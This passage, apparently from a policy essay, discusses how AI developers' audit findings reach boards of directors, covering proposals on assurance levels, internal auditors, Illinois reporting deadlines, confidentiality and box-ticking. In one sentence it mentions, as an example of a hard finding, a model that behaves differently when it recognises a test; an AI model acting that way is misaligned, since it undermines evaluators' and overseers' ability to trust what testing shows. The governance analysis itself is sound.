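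The Accord involves directors but sets no deadline. Article 37 does set one, but it could leave the matter to the compliance department. A developer could address both weaknesses without waiting for a new law by having its board committee sign the written answer within a month and send a copy to the auditor.

### Two proposals for informing the board

Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to boards and executives and making the reports easier for directors to use. Each report would present its scope, conclusions, reasoning and recommendations in a standard structure, and would carry one of four assurance levels to show how far readers could rely on it. At the lowest level, which matches the best current practice, auditors depend heavily on information from the company. At the highest, they could rule out any significant deception by the company, but audits at the top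 two levels are not yet feasible. A director who sees the lowest level on a reassuring report would know that it partly repeats what management told the auditor.

They also want auditors to state the assumptions behind each conclusion, and want a conclusion to lapse when its assumptions no longer hold. If a board read in March that monitoring covered every agent, and engineers replaced the software in June, the board would learn in June that it could no longer rely on that conclusion. Under a law requiring annual audits, the March report would remain the latest one until the following year.

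Gomez and colleagues propose giving the board internal auditors, like those in other industries, as its own source of information. These auditors could examine the models, the systems around them, and the company's governance. The researchers judge that audits of models give the most direct information about danger but cost the most and go out of date fastest. They expect audits of governance to be cheap and to stay valid for longer. These are their own assessments, since they found little evidence of anyone auditing AI developers' governance in this way.

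Governance audits would cover how a company escalates problems, so an internal auditor could check who received each of last year's outside reports and tell the board which findings managers had not passed on. Outside auditors in Illinois could do some of this too, because they have to assess whether the people in charge of the framework have enough authority. If no director is due to receive an auditor's reports, the auditor could raise that in the first one.

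Internal auditors could also conduct audits more than once a year. According to figures that Gomez and colleagues cite, major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a developer might release three between annual audits. But auditors with the right expertise are scarce, and they may find it hard to stay independent in a fast-moving company still run by its founders.

### Leaks, lawsuits and directors who are not engineers

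The risk of leaks is mainly an objection to giving government offices the full report, and there are safer ways to share it than sending them a copy. Illinois lets a developer require its auditor to read secret documents on the premises without taking notes. An official from the attorney general's office could read the audit report there too, so the state would learn the finding without storing the text.

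Directors may also fear that a report will become evidence against them, but under Delaware law staying ignorant is also a legal risk. The danger is greater for managers, because a finding that the company broke its framework can lead to a penalty in Illinois. Managers therefore have a reason to write a vague framework that is hard to break, and to dispute the word "material" in a draft report.

The Illinois deadline does not limit that dispute, because the 30 days begin when the developer receives the audit report, and the Act does not set a date by which the auditor must deliver it. If the auditor and the company spent four months exchanging drafts, the company could argue that the 30 days had not begun. Section 10A of American securities law has the same weakness. A rule requiring the auditor to send the first complete draft to the board committee and management at the same time would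 let directors see what changed.

Many directors are not engineers and could misread a technical report, as NASA's managers may have misread the slide about Columbia's foam. Some findings need expert interpretation, such as a claim that a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But directors do not need to understand machine learning to see the problem with monitoring only two-thirds of the agents. For harder findings, the auditor could explain the report to the committee without managers in the room, as internal auditors do in other industries. A company could also appoint a director with the right background, as Boeing agreed to do after its crashes.

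Box-ticking is harder to prevent. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise", and the Illinois law is open to this because the developer writes the framework that the auditor checks. A company that promised little could pass every year. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors also compare the company with the industry's best practice and choose their own measures. Auditors could then say more about a weak framework, but companies would have more grounds to call a finding a matter of opinion.

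A duty to answer can also become routine. A company that receives 60 recommendations might answer each one by saying only that it takes the matter seriously. This would be harder if every answer had to state what the company would change, by what date, and how someone could tell that the change had worked. The next auditor could then start by checking whether the company had met those dates.
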